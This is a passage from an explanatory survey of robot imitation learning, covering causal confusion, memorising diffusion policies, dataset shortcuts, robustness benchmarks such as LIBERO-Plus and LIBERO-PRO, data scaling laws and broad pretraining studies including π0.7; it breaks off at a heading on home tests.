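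HandsOn, published in October 2026, is harder because it uses robot hands with several fingers. Luo and colleagues collected 18,000 human demonstrations in simulation for 50 tasks and reserved 16 more tasks for testing. The best policy trained on many tasks at once succeeded in 29.1% of trials on the 50 tasks. GPT-6, which controlled the hand without training on the demonstrations, succeeded in 5.2% of trials on those tasks and 1.9% on the other 16. The trained policies' typical failures included pressing a tool's button while closing the fingers around it, and reaching a goal but not holding it. Luo and colleagues show videos of real robots but report no real-world success rate, so it is unknown how well HandsOn scores predict performance outside simulation.

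## Policies that rely on the wrong cues

A success rate measures how often a policy works, but not which parts of the input the policy uses. *CIVIL* (2025), a paper on visual imitation learning, gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to locate the cup by looking at the bowl. It would then grasp the cup in every recorded scene but reach for the wrong place when somebody moves the bowl.

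This mistake can send the robot towards the wrong place from the first step, however stable the arm is, whereas compounding error starts small. Held-out demonstrations don't expose it, because the bowl stands next to the cup in those too, and recording more demonstrations with the same arrangement doesn't correct it.

### Causal confusion

Causal confusion means mistaking something that merely accompanies the demonstrator's action for its cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates it with a neural network that learns to drive from images of both the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can therefore predict braking from the light and ignore the pedestrian in the road. When the network drives, the light comes on only after the network brakes, so a network that relies on the light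 doesn't brake. A second network, trained on the same images with the dashboard covered, has to use the road and drives well.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in five simulated tasks: driving an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar), making a one-legged robot hop (Hopper), and three Atari games. For each task, they trained some policies with the demonstrator's previous action in the input and others without it, keeping the networks and demonstrations otherwise the same. In the Atari games, the previous action appeared as a small number in a corner of the image. All the policies had almost no error on held-out demonstrations, but those that received the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, they had lower validation loss but earned less reward.

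The proposed fix searches for the parts of the input that the demonstrator actually used:

1. Split the input $x$ into $n$ separate features, and let a vector $G$ of zeros and ones switch each feature on or off.
2. Train one network, $\pi_G(x) = f(x \odot G,\, G)$, with a new random $G$ for each example, where $\odot$ multiplies each feature by its switch. The network then contains a policy for every subset of features.
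3. Run the policy with different choices of $G$ and record the total reward of each rollout.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the reward from $G$, try more of the subsets it favours, and finally keep the features with positive weights.

Thirty features have about a billion subsets, but the linear model makes it unnecessary to try them all. On MountainCar and Hopper, the method needed only tens of rollouts to approach the performance of policies that had never received the misleading cue. A variant replaces the reward in step 3 with an expert's answers in the states where the candidate policies disagree most. This variant needed far fewer answers than DAgger, which took hundreds on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards. However, the variant did not work on the Atari games.

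The fix requires either a reward or an expert who can be consulted after the demonstrations are recorded. It also requires features that separate causes from other cues. Mixing the features lowered the reward on MountainCar. De Haan and colleagues tested the fix only in simple settings, with a cue they had added.

### Copying the previous action

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies a common form of causal confusion, in which a policy that sees past observations learns to repeat its last action. Suppose an operator alternates between moving the arm and holding it still, switching every two seconds. At fifty steps a second, a policy that always repeats the last action matches the recordings at 99 out of 100 steps and is wrong only when the operator decides to switch. But the policy never moves the arm if it starts at rest.

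Giving a policy more history can make it worse, because past observations reveal past actions even when the input doesn't list them. De Haan and colleagues cite driving results from a simulation in *Grand Theft Auto V*. A network that also received the car's recent path predicted held-out demonstrations better than one without it (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But when driving, it covered about half the distance and had more interventions (2.9 against 1.3) and more collisions (6.5 against 3.4), although these counts varied widely.

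Giving a policy speed as an input can have the same effect as giving it history. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes the "inertia problem", in which a driving policy that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. It also describes a network component that could reproduce part of its training target exactly by copying its input, so no amount of data would have prevented the copying.

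Researchers disagree about what to call these failures. Spencer and colleagues regard them as covariate shift caused by feedback. A car that never starts fits both this description and reliance on the wrong cues. The feedback description fits the coffee robot less well, because the robot did not move the bowl.

Leaving out history can also cause failures, as when the forest drone hit trees it had just dodged. The 2020 copycat paper keeps the history but trains the policy not to depend on the previous action, without running the policy during training. Some recent policies benefit from memory. *SimpleMemVLA* (2026), a VLA that receives past video, succeeded in 94.0% of trials on RMBench, a benchmark of tasks that require memory, and in 97.5% on the standard LIBERO benchmark.

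### Recalling stored action sequences

A policy can also associate whole action sequences with images from its training data. He, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* that a diffusion policy trained on little data works much like a lookup table that finds the training image most similar to the current one and returns the action sequence recorded with it. They trained a policy to grasp a cup using one demonstration for each of 30 cup positions, with one fixed camera and one on the robot's wrist.

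To distinguish recall from generalisation, they compared each action sequence from the policy with the two nearest recorded ones:

$$S = 1 - \frac{d(\text{output},\ \text{nearest recording})}{d(\text{nearest recording},\ \text{second-nearest recording})}$$

Here $d$ is the average distance between two sequences. An exact copy of a recording scores 1, and a path halfway between two recordings scores 0.5. The score was close to 1 when the cup was at a training position. When He and colleagues placed the cup between training positions, the policy closely followed one of the neighbouring recordings instead of a path between them.

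They then replaced the fixed camera's image with a picture of a cat or a dog. The policy still produced a sequence that closely resembled a recording. It tended to produce the same one or two sequences when given unfamiliar images.

He and colleagues next built an explicit lookup table. A small network converts the current observation into a short list of numbers, and the table returns the recorded sequence whose numbers are most similar. The table can also raise an alarm if it contains nothing similar.

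| | Diffusion policy | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed from the 30 training positions | 100% | 100% |
| Time per decision | 2.65 s | 0.009 s (0.34%) |
| Memory | 5.3 GB | 45.5 MB (0.85%) |

These completion rates are for cup positions in the recordings, where a lookup table should do well. The task was short and had only one demonstration per position. The similarity score measures whether the policy recalled a sequence, not whether the sequence was useful. He and colleagues leave open whether the lookup table would match the policy on larger datasets.

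Their toy experiment suggests that diffusion models can generalize beyond their training examples with enough data. A large diffusion model trained on 20 points from a star-shaped outline reproduced only those points, while the same kind of model trained on 100,000 points recovered the whole outline. In 2025 they judged that robot policies did not yet have enough data to generalize this way. The cup experiment is therefore weak evidence about VLAs trained on very large datasets.

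A policy that recalls demonstrations can still respond to changes during a task, because it can select a different recording after each new observation. *Hetero-Associative Visuomotor Memory* (2026) presents a policy designed to build its actions from recalled demonstrations. On LIBERO, responding to new observations during the rollout raised its success rate by 13 to 43 percentage points over replaying actions without them.

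### Shortcuts in pooled datasets

Large datasets can contain misleading cues of their own. Open X-Embodiment pools more than a million robot episodes from many separate collections. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested three policies trained on this dataset. They instructed each policy to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene, but all three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can, a task from a different collection.

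Each collection has its own tasks, camera positions and backgrounds, so the appearance of a scene can reveal the task without the instruction. Shortcut learning is reliance on such irrelevant features. Let $u$ be a relevant factor, such as the instruction, and $v$ an irrelevant one, such as the viewpoint. For two equally large collections that share no instructions or viewpoints, and in which the two factors vary independently, Xing and colleagues derive

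$$\frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)} = \frac{4}{C+4},$$

where $I$ is mutual information (how much one factor reveals about the other), $H$ is entropy (how varied a factor is), and $C$ adds up the entropies of both factors within each collection, in bits. If each collection has one instruction and one viewpoint, $C$ is 0 and the result is 1, so the viewpoint reveals the instruction completely. With four equally common instructions and four equally common viewpoints in each collection, $C$ is 8 and the result falls to 1/3. Overlap between the collections can reduce it further.

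Xing and colleagues also tested this on a real robot arm. They fine-tuned π0 to handle two objects, recording each from a different camera position. When they switched the cameras, the policy succeeded in only 20% of trials and often did the task it had learned from that camera position. Adding demonstrations of a third object from both positions raised success to 75% and stopped the policy from confusing the tasks. Artificial images of each original scene from the other camera's position raised success to 55%.

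More variety can also make a policy worse. In simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave every task its own viewpoint. A small VLA's success rate on new combinations of task and viewpoint dropped to zero, because the viewpoint now identified the task exactly. Variety helps when the cue and the task change independently.

### LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO

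Many VLAs succeed in more than 90% of trials on LIBERO, where the test scenes are nearly identical to those in the demonstrations. Two modified versions of LIBERO from 2025 test whether these scores depend on this similarity.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) created 10,030 variants with seven kinds of change. The table gives success rates for two policies they tested, π0 and OpenVLA-OFT, and for two VLAs from 2026, *StellaVLA* (2026) and QuoVLA. *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026) lists the QuoVLA results. All four policies were trained on standard LIBERO data without the variants.

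| Change | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | StellaVLA | QuoVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard LIBERO) | 94.2% | 97.1% | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Camera viewpoint | 13.8% | 56.4% | 70.5% | 82.3% |
| Robot's starting pose | 6.0% | 31.9% | 74.8% | 87.6% |
| Wording of the instruction | 58.8% | 79.5% | 95.3% | 88.2% |
| Lighting | 85.0% | 88.7% | 95.7% | 98.2% |
| Background | 81.4% | 93.3% | 95.2% | 95.9% |
| Image noise | 79.0% | 75.8% | 92.8% | 90.8% |
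| Object layout | 68.9% | 74.2% | 79.3% | 89.3% |
| All variants | 53.6% | 69.6% | 85.1% | 90.3% |

The best policies of 2026 have recovered most of the loss, but others still have clear weaknesses. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a policy that scored 96.75% on LIBERO but 80.03% on the variants. It scored 94.9% under changed lighting, 65.7% with new camera viewpoints and 60.8% from new starting poses. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports almost the opposite pattern, with 77.2% for camera viewpoints and 53.5% for lighting.

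A policy's score can drop even if it didn't rely on a wrong cue. For example, it may fail after a camera moves because it has never seen a similar image. In a more direct test, Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction. Its success rate hardly changed on one group of tasks and fell substantially only on the long ones. In another test, they kept the scene but changed both the instruction and the goal from the alphabet soup to the tomato sauce. Success dropped almost to zero, and policies tended to carry out the original task. A policy can therefore score well on reworded instructions because it ignores them.

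In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that a policy made nearly the same movements when given a string of random letters as when told to put salad dressing in a basket. It also reached for the bottle's usual spot when the bottle was gone, and grasped a can of alphabet soup that stood there instead.

LIBERO-PRO tests policies under five kinds of change, including swapped object positions and new goals. The next table shows each policy's average success over the benchmark's four groups of tasks. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) measured the results for its own policy and collected the others from the public leaderboard.

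| Change | OpenVLA | π0.5 | RageVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance of objects | 93% | 96% | 72% |
| Wording of the instruction | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| Surroundings | 68% | 53% | 86% |
| Positions swapped | 0% | 21% | 59% |
| New goal | 0% | 1% | 52% |

The success rate of π0.5 averaged 21% but varied widely between objects. *RHO* (2026) reports that after position swaps, π0.5 always succeeded with the barbecue sauce and succeeded about half the time with the butter, but almost never with most other objects.

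The scores for new goals are probably too low for some policies. Singh and Kanjilal point out that the usual test software reads the instruction from a file name, which LIBERO-PRO leaves unchanged. A policy may therefore have received the old instruction while the software checked for the new goal. In an independent test, π0.5's score on new goals rose from 4% to 26% once it received the correct instruction. The same flaw would make the rewording test meaningless, because the policy would never receive the new wording. Singh and Kanjilal could not determine which leaderboard entries the flaw affects.

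Even so, a policy that is robust on one benchmark may not be robust on the other. *An Action Is Worth One Patch* lists π0.5 at 77.4% on LIBERO-Plus, but on LIBERO-PRO it averaged only 21% on position swaps and 26% on new goals even with the correct instruction. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) reports higher averages on LIBERO-PRO, about 42% on position swaps and 48% on new goals.

### Do varied data or causal methods solve the problem?

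RageVLA is the strongest support here for the view that better data can remove wrong cues. Singh and Kanjilal generated more than 130,000 training rollouts from LIBERO's demonstrations by randomly moving and rotating the objects and by transferring tasks to other rooms and tables. The policy also receives a list of detected objects and their positions.

In one test, the positions in this list were shuffled but the camera images were left unchanged. Success in the original layouts fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, so the policy was using the positions rather than replaying a familiar path. When the target object was moved 28 cm along one axis, RageVLA succeeded in 86.5% of trials and π0.5 in 10.5%. At the same distance along the other axis, RageVLA succeeded in only 49.5%, partly because some of those trials were impossible.

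The training data did not vary the colour or texture of objects, and RageVLA did worse than π0.5 when these changed. Fei and colleagues found a similar limit when they trained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations. Success with new camera viewpoints rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but success from new starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. Varied data can stop a policy from relying on a particular cue, but only if the people who create the data think to vary that cue. RageVLA's results all come from simulation, and Singh and Kanjilal did not test the varied data without the list of positions.

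Causal methods try to identify the right cues without recording every variation, but they need other information or assumptions. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) controls the starting state to find misleading inputs, but tests this on only two simple simulated tasks. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where people look. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) reports much better robustness to visual changes on LIBERO-Plus, but its method still has trouble with instructions and starting poses.

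Behaviour cloning can also learn a biased policy when a robot observes part of the relevant state only through noisy sensors, whether the policy uses those readings or ignores them. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error And Distribution Shift* (Bo and Ghassami, 2026) studies this problem.

The coffee robot shows how this can happen. Suppose that the cup's position varies between demonstrations with a standard deviation of 2 cm, and that the robot's reading of it, $m$, has an error of 1 cm. The bowl's position $b$ is always 10 cm from the cup, give or take 0.5 cm, and the robot measures it exactly. If the errors are independent and positions are measured from the cup's average position, the linear prediction with the smallest squared error is

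$$\hat{a} = 0.19\,m + 0.76\,(b - 10).$$

The prediction depends four times as much on the bowl as on the cup, because the bowl is the more precise guide in the recordings. If someone moves the bowl 20 cm, the gripper misses by about 15 cm. More demonstrations of the same kind would only make the estimated weights for the bowl and the cup more precise.

Bo and Ghassami's method, CausIL, treats the noisy readings as indirect indicators of the true state. Under certain conditions, it can recover the intended policy from demonstrations without rewards or further help from the expert. It is hard to tell from the recordings whether a household dataset meets these conditions because, as de Haan and colleagues note, causes cannot in general be inferred from observation alone. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* observes that most known cases of causal confusion have needed their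 own fix, and that nobody has shown that such a fix works on another case. The general remedy it names is to keep asking the expert during training, as DAgger does, but this is expensive.

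## How broader training data affects robustness

RageVLA's results showed that the benefit of broader data depends on what varies across the added recordings. For example, a developer who has fifty recordings of one mug in one kitchen and can make a thousand more could record very different things, such as other mugs or other kitchens.

| What the developer adds | What it can cover | What it leaves out |
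|---|---|---|
| The same mug and kitchen again | Other starting positions, small mistakes and recoveries | Any change to the room or the mug |
| More kitchens | Lighting, backgrounds, clutter, counter heights | Mugs that need a different grip |
| More mugs | Sizes, shapes, colours and handles | Kitchens that look different |
| More tasks | Movements and instructions that the policy can combine | Practice at the exact movement a precise task needs |
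| More kinds of robot | Other arms, grippers and camera positions | How this particular arm reaches and grips |

None of these additions helps when the right action depends on information missing from the policy's input, such as whether a dry-looking counter is wet or which shelf another owner would choose.

### More demonstrations of one scene

In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) measured how much policies gain from more demonstrations in a single scene. He used the same green-ball task and four kinds of policy as in his study of validation loss. Ball positions varied between demonstrations, and the tests used ten fixed layouts within the area the demonstrations covered. Apart from dimmer light, the tests included no new surroundings or objects.

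| Success rate by number of demonstrations | 12 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 3% | 28% | 45% | 93% | 88% |
| π0.5 | 40% | 70% | 68% | 75% | 73% |
| SmolVLA | 5% | 10% | 53% | 35% | 38% |
| Diffusion policy, idle frames removed | 0% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 40% |

ACT, a small policy with no robot pretraining, improved the most with more demonstrations. With 12, it usually closed its gripper beside the ball. With 25 or 50, it reached the ball in most rollouts but often lost its grip, and with 100 or 200 it delivered nearly every ball it carried. π0.5 was pretrained on many robots and tasks, which replaced dozens of demonstrations. With 12 demonstrations, it reached the ball in 27 of 40 rollouts, compared with 6 of 60 for ACT. Its remaining failures were mostly in grasping.

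The dips in the lower two rows have causes other than the amount of data. SmolVLA's arm started less often after 50 demonstrations, but its success rate when it did start stayed between 61% and 71%. One of the two diffusion policies trained on 100 demonstrations failed all 20 of its rollouts.

π0.5 may keep improving beyond 25 demonstrations, and ACT may not be the better policy from 100 onwards. Each percentage comes from 20 to 50 rollouts, so the 18- and 15-point gaps between the two policies could be due to chance. Cowling also trained each kind of policy for a fixed number of updates, whatever the size of the dataset. With 200 demonstrations, π0.5 went through its data less than twice and may have needed longer training. In his validation study, only the diffusion policies with 100 or 200 demonstrations were still improving on held-out recordings when training stopped. This is some evidence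 against undertraining in π0.5, but held-out error was a poor predictor of success on this arm.

For π0.5, the choice of which weights to train mattered more than the amount of data. It succeeded in 130 of 200 rollouts when Cowling trained all the weights in the part of the network that generates actions. It succeeded in only 4 of 110 when he trained low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to the model to save memory and made up 0.07% of it. A tenfold higher learning rate raised one adapter model from 0 to 5 successes in 10, so the poor results probably came from bad tuning rather than a limit of the method. A single failed fine-tuning run is therefore weak evidence against a pretrained policy.

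### More places and objects

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) examined how a policy's performance in new places depends on the number of places and objects in its training data. The researchers recorded over 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran more than 15,000 rollouts on real robots. The two main tasks were pouring water from a bottle into a mug and setting a computer mouse on its pad.

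For each task, the researchers recorded 32 objects in one place, one object in 32 places, and 32 places with a different object in each. They trained policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of these and tested them only on objects or places absent from the training data. Testers gave each step of the task up to three points, and dividing the total by the maximum gave a score $S$ between 0 and 1. The shortfall from a perfect score roughly followed a power law,

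$$1 - S \approx \beta X^{-\alpha},$$

where $X$ is the number of training objects, places or pairs of the two, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. Under such a law, every doubling of $X$ cuts the shortfall by the same percentage. New objects were easier than new places. Eight training objects were enough for a score above 0.8 on both tasks, and 32 for a score above 0.9.

Scores did not follow a clear power law in the number of demonstrations. They rose quickly at first and levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per pair. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) quotes figures for the pouring task in which going from one training place to sixteen raised the score from 0.14 to 0.74. Recording four objects instead of one in each of the sixteen places gave a score of 0.73.

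The researchers therefore recommended recording in as many places as possible, with one object in each place and 50 demonstrations per object. They tested this approach with 32 place-object pairs on the two original tasks and two new ones, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Four people recorded the data for both new tasks in one afternoon. Success rates ranged from 85.0% to 92.5% over 40 trials per task, in eight new places and with new objects. The standard deviation between places was 10 to 19 percentage points, so a robot that averaged near 90% could still perform noticeably worse in some places.

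Much higher scores would require many more pairs. For the mouse task, the score was 0.93 with 32 pairs, and the fitted law predicts that reaching 0.99 would take 1,191. About 37 times as many pairs would thus cut the shortfall to roughly a seventh. The researchers did not test this prediction. It extrapolates far beyond the six points used to fit the line and assumes that more variety could eventually remove every error, including those caused by the gripper or the camera.

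The policy's success depended on the variety in the large image collection used to pretrain its vision network, as well as the variety in the 32 places. The pouring score was 0.90 when the pretrained network was fully fine-tuned, 0.00 when it was kept fixed during training, and 0.03 when a network of the same size started from random weights.

### What later studies changed

Later work supports the general trend. *HubEgo-100K* cites a similar improvement for π0.5 in unseen homes as the number of training locations grew from 3 to 104. In *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026), where a box drawn around the target object guides the policy, results kept improving up to 16 training objects, although each added object helped less. Some developers now use the laws to check new ways of recording demonstrations. *RoboPocket* (2026) tested whether data collected with a phone-based system in 32 places followed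 the same pattern.

The figure of 50 demonstrations per place doesn't seem to be a general minimum. *Real2Worlds2Real* (2026) spread 1,000 demonstrations of a cup-stacking task over 10 to 1,000 simulated worlds. Performance on 100 unseen scenes kept improving as the number of worlds grew, even when each world had only one demonstration on average. With a fixed set of worlds, performance levelled off as the number of demonstrations grew. Corrective demonstrations from failed rollouts then raised it further, in line with DAgger's results.

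Other studies separated kinds of variety that the 2024 work had combined. In simulation, *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) found that training in more scenes helped most with new scenes, and training on more objects helped most with new objects. Object variety was more effective overall. These policies improved partly through reinforcement learning, so the results may not carry over exactly to imitation learning. *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025) found changes in camera viewpoint especially difficult. Increasing the number of training environments from 100 to 10,000 raised success with new viewpoints only from 27% to 43%.

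Pretraining on a broad range of tasks can work better than pretraining only on data that looks relevant. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared policies pretrained on three equally large samples from a collection of more than a million recordings made with one model of robot. All three policies were then fine-tuned on the same four tasks, including folding shorts and making a sandwich. The policy pretrained on few scenes scored 0.33 on average. The policy pretrained on many scenes, but only on the tasks most relevant to the tests, scored 0.36. The policy pretrained on random recordings from every task scored 0.46, although fewer of those recordings showed the skills that the tests required (59.2% against 71.1%).

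Variety in robot bodies mattered less in tests by Shi and colleagues. A policy pretrained on a single robot adapted to other robots about as well as, or better than, one pretrained on Open X-Embodiment, even though Open X-Embodiment included the test robot. They present this as proof that a policy can transfer well without pretraining on many bodies, not that using one body is always best.

Some variety in demonstrations is harmful. For example, two operators may follow the same path at different speeds, so nearly the same observation is paired with different action chunks. When Shi and colleagues removed this ambiguity about speed but kept the variety of paths, performance rose by 15%, as much as they would have expected from 2.5 times the pretraining data.

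*Teach and Grow* (2026) points out that these laws mostly describe how policies improve before deployment, not how a robot could keep adding skills once in use.

### The Toyota Research Institute study

A policy that has learned hundreds of tasks might become more robust at each of them. The Toyota Research Institute tested this in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). Its "large behavior model" is a diffusion policy trained on about 1,700 hours of data. The institute collected 545 of these hours itself, covering 532 tasks, and the rest came from Open X-Embodiment. For each test task, the team fine-tuned the large behavior model on demonstrations of that task and compared it with a policy of the same design trained on that task alone.

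The comparison used 1,800 real-world rollouts and more than 47,000 simulated ones, usually 50 real or 200 simulated rollouts for each combination of task, policy and condition. The people evaluating the real robots did not know which policy they were running. They tested the policies in random order and overlaid a transparent image on the camera view so they could put every object back in the same place. The team tried to choose tasks with success rates near 50%, where differences are easiest to detect, so the differences between policies are more informative than the success rates.

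The team created a shift in simulation by changing the lighting, textures, colours and camera settings, and by adding clutter to some scenes. On the real robots, it used either a robot station that was not in the fine-tuning data or new objects among clutter. The table gives the number of comparisons in which the fine-tuned broad model had a significantly higher success rate than the single-task policy.

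| Tasks | Normal conditions | Imposed shift |
|---|---|---|
| In the broad training data, simulated | 3 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| In the broad training data, real | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| New and short, simulated | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| New and long, simulated | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| New and long, real | 2 of 5 | Not tested |

The rise from 3 to 10 is good evidence that broad training protects against changes in appearance. Success fell on most tasks under shift, but the broad model kept more of its advantage. The real-world counts show no such rise, possibly because 50 rollouts can reveal only large differences. On the five long simulated tasks, neither policy finished often under shift, so their success rates could not differ much, but the broad model still got significantly further on four of them.

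Broad training also reduced the need for new demonstrations. In a real-world test of setting a breakfast table, the single-task policy never finished, and the broad model made more progress after fine-tuning on only 15% of the same demonstrations. The Toyota team estimates that, overall, fine-tuning matched single-task training with a third to a fifth as much task data. In simulation, with a small, fixed amount of task data, progress rose steadily as the pretraining data grew from a quarter of the institute's tasks to the full mixture.

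The broad model also failed in ways the single-task policies did not. After fine-tuning, it succeeded at turning a cup upside down in 33.5% of simulated rollouts, far less often than the single-task policy. In 89 of 200 rollouts, the robot never left its starting pose. This freezing disappeared under the imposed shift, but there the broad model did worse at stacking plates from a rack.

Without fine-tuning, the broad model had no consistent advantage. Averaged over familiar tasks, it matched the single-task policies in simulation and did worse on the real robots under normal conditions. The team partly blames the model's small language component, which often failed to direct it to the right task. Removing idle frames from the training data helped the single-task policies in simulation, but it unexpectedly made the broad model carry out unrequested tasks more often before fine-tuning.

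After the tests, the team found an error in its pretraining code. The code rescaled every measurement and action to a standard range using limits calculated separately for each data source, but for some examples it used the wrong source's limits. Repeating the real-world tests would have been too expensive, so the team retrained the model and ran a smaller comparison in simulation. The corrected model performed about the same as the original under normal conditions and better when conditions shifted. The published results may therefore understate the benefit of broad training.

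The statistics account for variation between rollouts but not between training runs. Retraining the same model with a different random start could change some results for individual tasks.

### Adding data from other sources

Robot recordings are scarce compared with images and text. In co-training, a policy learns from both recordings on its own robot and other kinds of data. *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (Lin, Arora and colleagues, 2026) compared five kinds of additional data, using about 4,000 hours of robot and human recordings and 50 million samples of images with text. The study evaluated 89 policies in 58,000 simulated and 2,835 real rollouts.

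| Added data | Effect under shift and on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers about images | Clear improvement |
| Written descriptions of the robot's recorded movements | Clear improvement |
| Recordings from other robots | Clear improvement, mainly when used in a first phase of training |
| Videos of people | Improvement with written descriptions; with automatically extracted motion codes, only when robot data was scarce |
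| The robot's own actions, recoded as discrete symbols | No significant benefit, and worse results on new tasks with one coding method |

None of these additions significantly changed performance on familiar tasks under normal conditions, so a benchmark limited to those conditions would not have detected any of their benefit.

The useful kinds of data also worked when combined. The policy trained on all of them succeeded in 72.6% of simulated rollouts on new tasks. After fine-tuning on 200 demonstrations per task, it completed an average of 90.2% of the steps in three long real-world tasks, including storing clean dishes.

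Lin and colleagues also tested the vision-language network inside each policy on ordinary questions about images. The network lost its ability to produce language when trained on robot data alone, but kept it when image questions were mixed in. Policies generalised better when their networks had kept more of their original abilities, which suggests that part of the benefit of broader training data comes from preserving what the network learned from the internet. Lin and colleagues caution that this link needs closer study.

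### Labels that make poor demonstrations useful

Large collections inevitably contain slow, clumsy and failed attempts. Ordinary behaviour cloning treats them all as good examples. If $m$ stands for the manner of an attempt, for instance careful or sloppy, the policy learns a mixture:

$$\pi(a \mid o) = \sum_m P(m \mid o)\,\pi(a \mid o, m).$$

If 40% of the shirt-folding recordings are sloppy at a given point in the task, a policy that copies them accurately will be sloppy there about 40% of the time. Discarding those recordings avoids the problem but also loses the unusual situations they contain. The alternative is to train the policy with $m$ as an input, then set $m$ to request careful actions when the policy runs on the robot.

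Physical Intelligence used this approach in π0.7, a VLA with about five billion parameters presented in April 2026 (Ai, Amin et al., 2026). Each training episode carries labels for its length, its quality on a scale from 1 to 5, and whether the robot was making a mistake in the current segment. Further inputs describe the strategy in more detail, including the next subtask in words (such as picking up the peeler) and sometimes an image of how the scene should look a few seconds later. During training, the developers randomly leave out some of these inputs so that the policy can also work without them. When running the robot, they always request quality 5, no mistakes and a speed typical of the fastest recordings.

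In a laundry-folding experiment, Ai and colleagues ranked human demonstrations by quality and speed. They then trained two models, one with labels and one without, on each of the best 30%, 50%, 80% and 100% of the data. Performance kept improving with labels as they added worse demonstrations, but could decline without them.

The labels also let π0.7 learn from robots' own rollouts, including failures and data from earlier models improved with reinforcement learning. Removing these rollouts from the training data lowered performance on the dexterous tasks tested, especially the number completed per hour. π0.7's skill at these tasks therefore comes only partly from human demonstrations.

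### New tasks and a robot with no folding data

π0.7 carried out several short tasks for which Physical Intelligence had collected no robot data, such as scooping rice into a cooker and wiping headphones with a cloth. Longer ones, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, were too complex for a single instruction. A person first had to coach the robot through them in words, one step at a time. Ai and colleagues then trained a second model to produce such instructions, and with it the robot did about as well as with the live coach.

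In some tests, robots were asked to put rubbish in the tub and dishes in the bin, the opposite of what the training recordings always showed. π0.7 followed such requests much more often than its predecessors. However, it needed generated images of the intended result to move food from a microwave to a fridge, because the recordings only showed food going from fridge to microwave.

In another test, π0.7 had to fold a shirt with two UR5e arms, which are larger and heavier than the arms used to collect most of the folding data. The company had recorded no laundry folding on the UR5e system. π0.7 succeeded in 80% of trials and completed 85.6% of the task on average. Ten experienced operators, who were also folding a shirt with these arms for the first time, succeeded in 80.6% of trials and completed 90.9% of the task on average. The operators would probably have improved with practice.

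Operators of the smaller robot often tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, while the π0.7 policy gripped it from straight above, which suited the larger UR5e arms. The policy did more than replay a folding demonstration, but its training data included the UR5e arms doing other tasks, where a vertical grip may have been common.

Ai and colleagues report that, in the company's tests of its own model, success rates were 60% to 80% on unseen tasks and unseen combinations of task and robot, and often above 90% on familiar tasks.

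### Extrapolation or wider coverage?

Broad data would produce power laws like these if it simply left fewer gaps. Consider a policy whose error in a new kitchen is proportional to the difference between that kitchen and the most similar recorded one. If kitchens vary along $d$ independent dimensions, the typical difference shrinks roughly as $X^{-1/d}$ with $X$ recorded kitchens, which is a power law. Other mechanisms could produce the same curve, so the fit does not prove this explanation.

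The way researchers define "new" also supports the explanation that broader training data helps by covering more of what the policy meets in testing. In the 2024 scaling study, the test objects belonged to the same categories as the training objects. In the simulated tests by Lin and colleagues, the objects and surroundings of an unseen task all appeared in the training data. For example, a policy might have learned to put object A on C and object B on D, and then have to put A on D. The policy must recombine what it learned, which a table of stored action sequences could not do, but every part of the task is familiar.

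π0.7 offers the best evidence for recombination on real robots. Ai and colleagues trained one version without the 20% of the data that had the most varied tasks, and another without a random 20%. On unseen short tasks, the first version did much worse, although both had the same amount of data. The ability to do new tasks therefore came largely from the variety of old ones.

It is unclear how different the new tasks were from the old ones. Appliances similar to the air fryer appeared in videos of people and in outside datasets, and Ai and colleagues acknowledge that related skills may occur elsewhere in their data under other labels. They suggest that the model may mostly be "remixing" what it has learned, and argue that this would be just as useful in practice. For an owner, that is true only when the recordings contain all the necessary parts of the new task. A policy that has opened many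 doors by pulling and many drawers by pushing may manage a cupboard that opens with a push. If the cupboard has a child lock unlike anything in the recordings, the policy may have nothing suitable to recombine.

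## Tests in homes the robot has not seen

In a stranger's home, a robot encounters many unfamiliar features at once, such as a child lock. Three companies have published results from such homes. Physical Intelligence tested π0.5 in three homes in 2025, Figure tested its Helix 2.5 policy in thirty in September 2026, and Sunday reported in December 2026 on twenty households that had used its Memo robot. All three companies had already trained their robots on the chores elsewhere, and each measured something different.

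### Why homes are difficult

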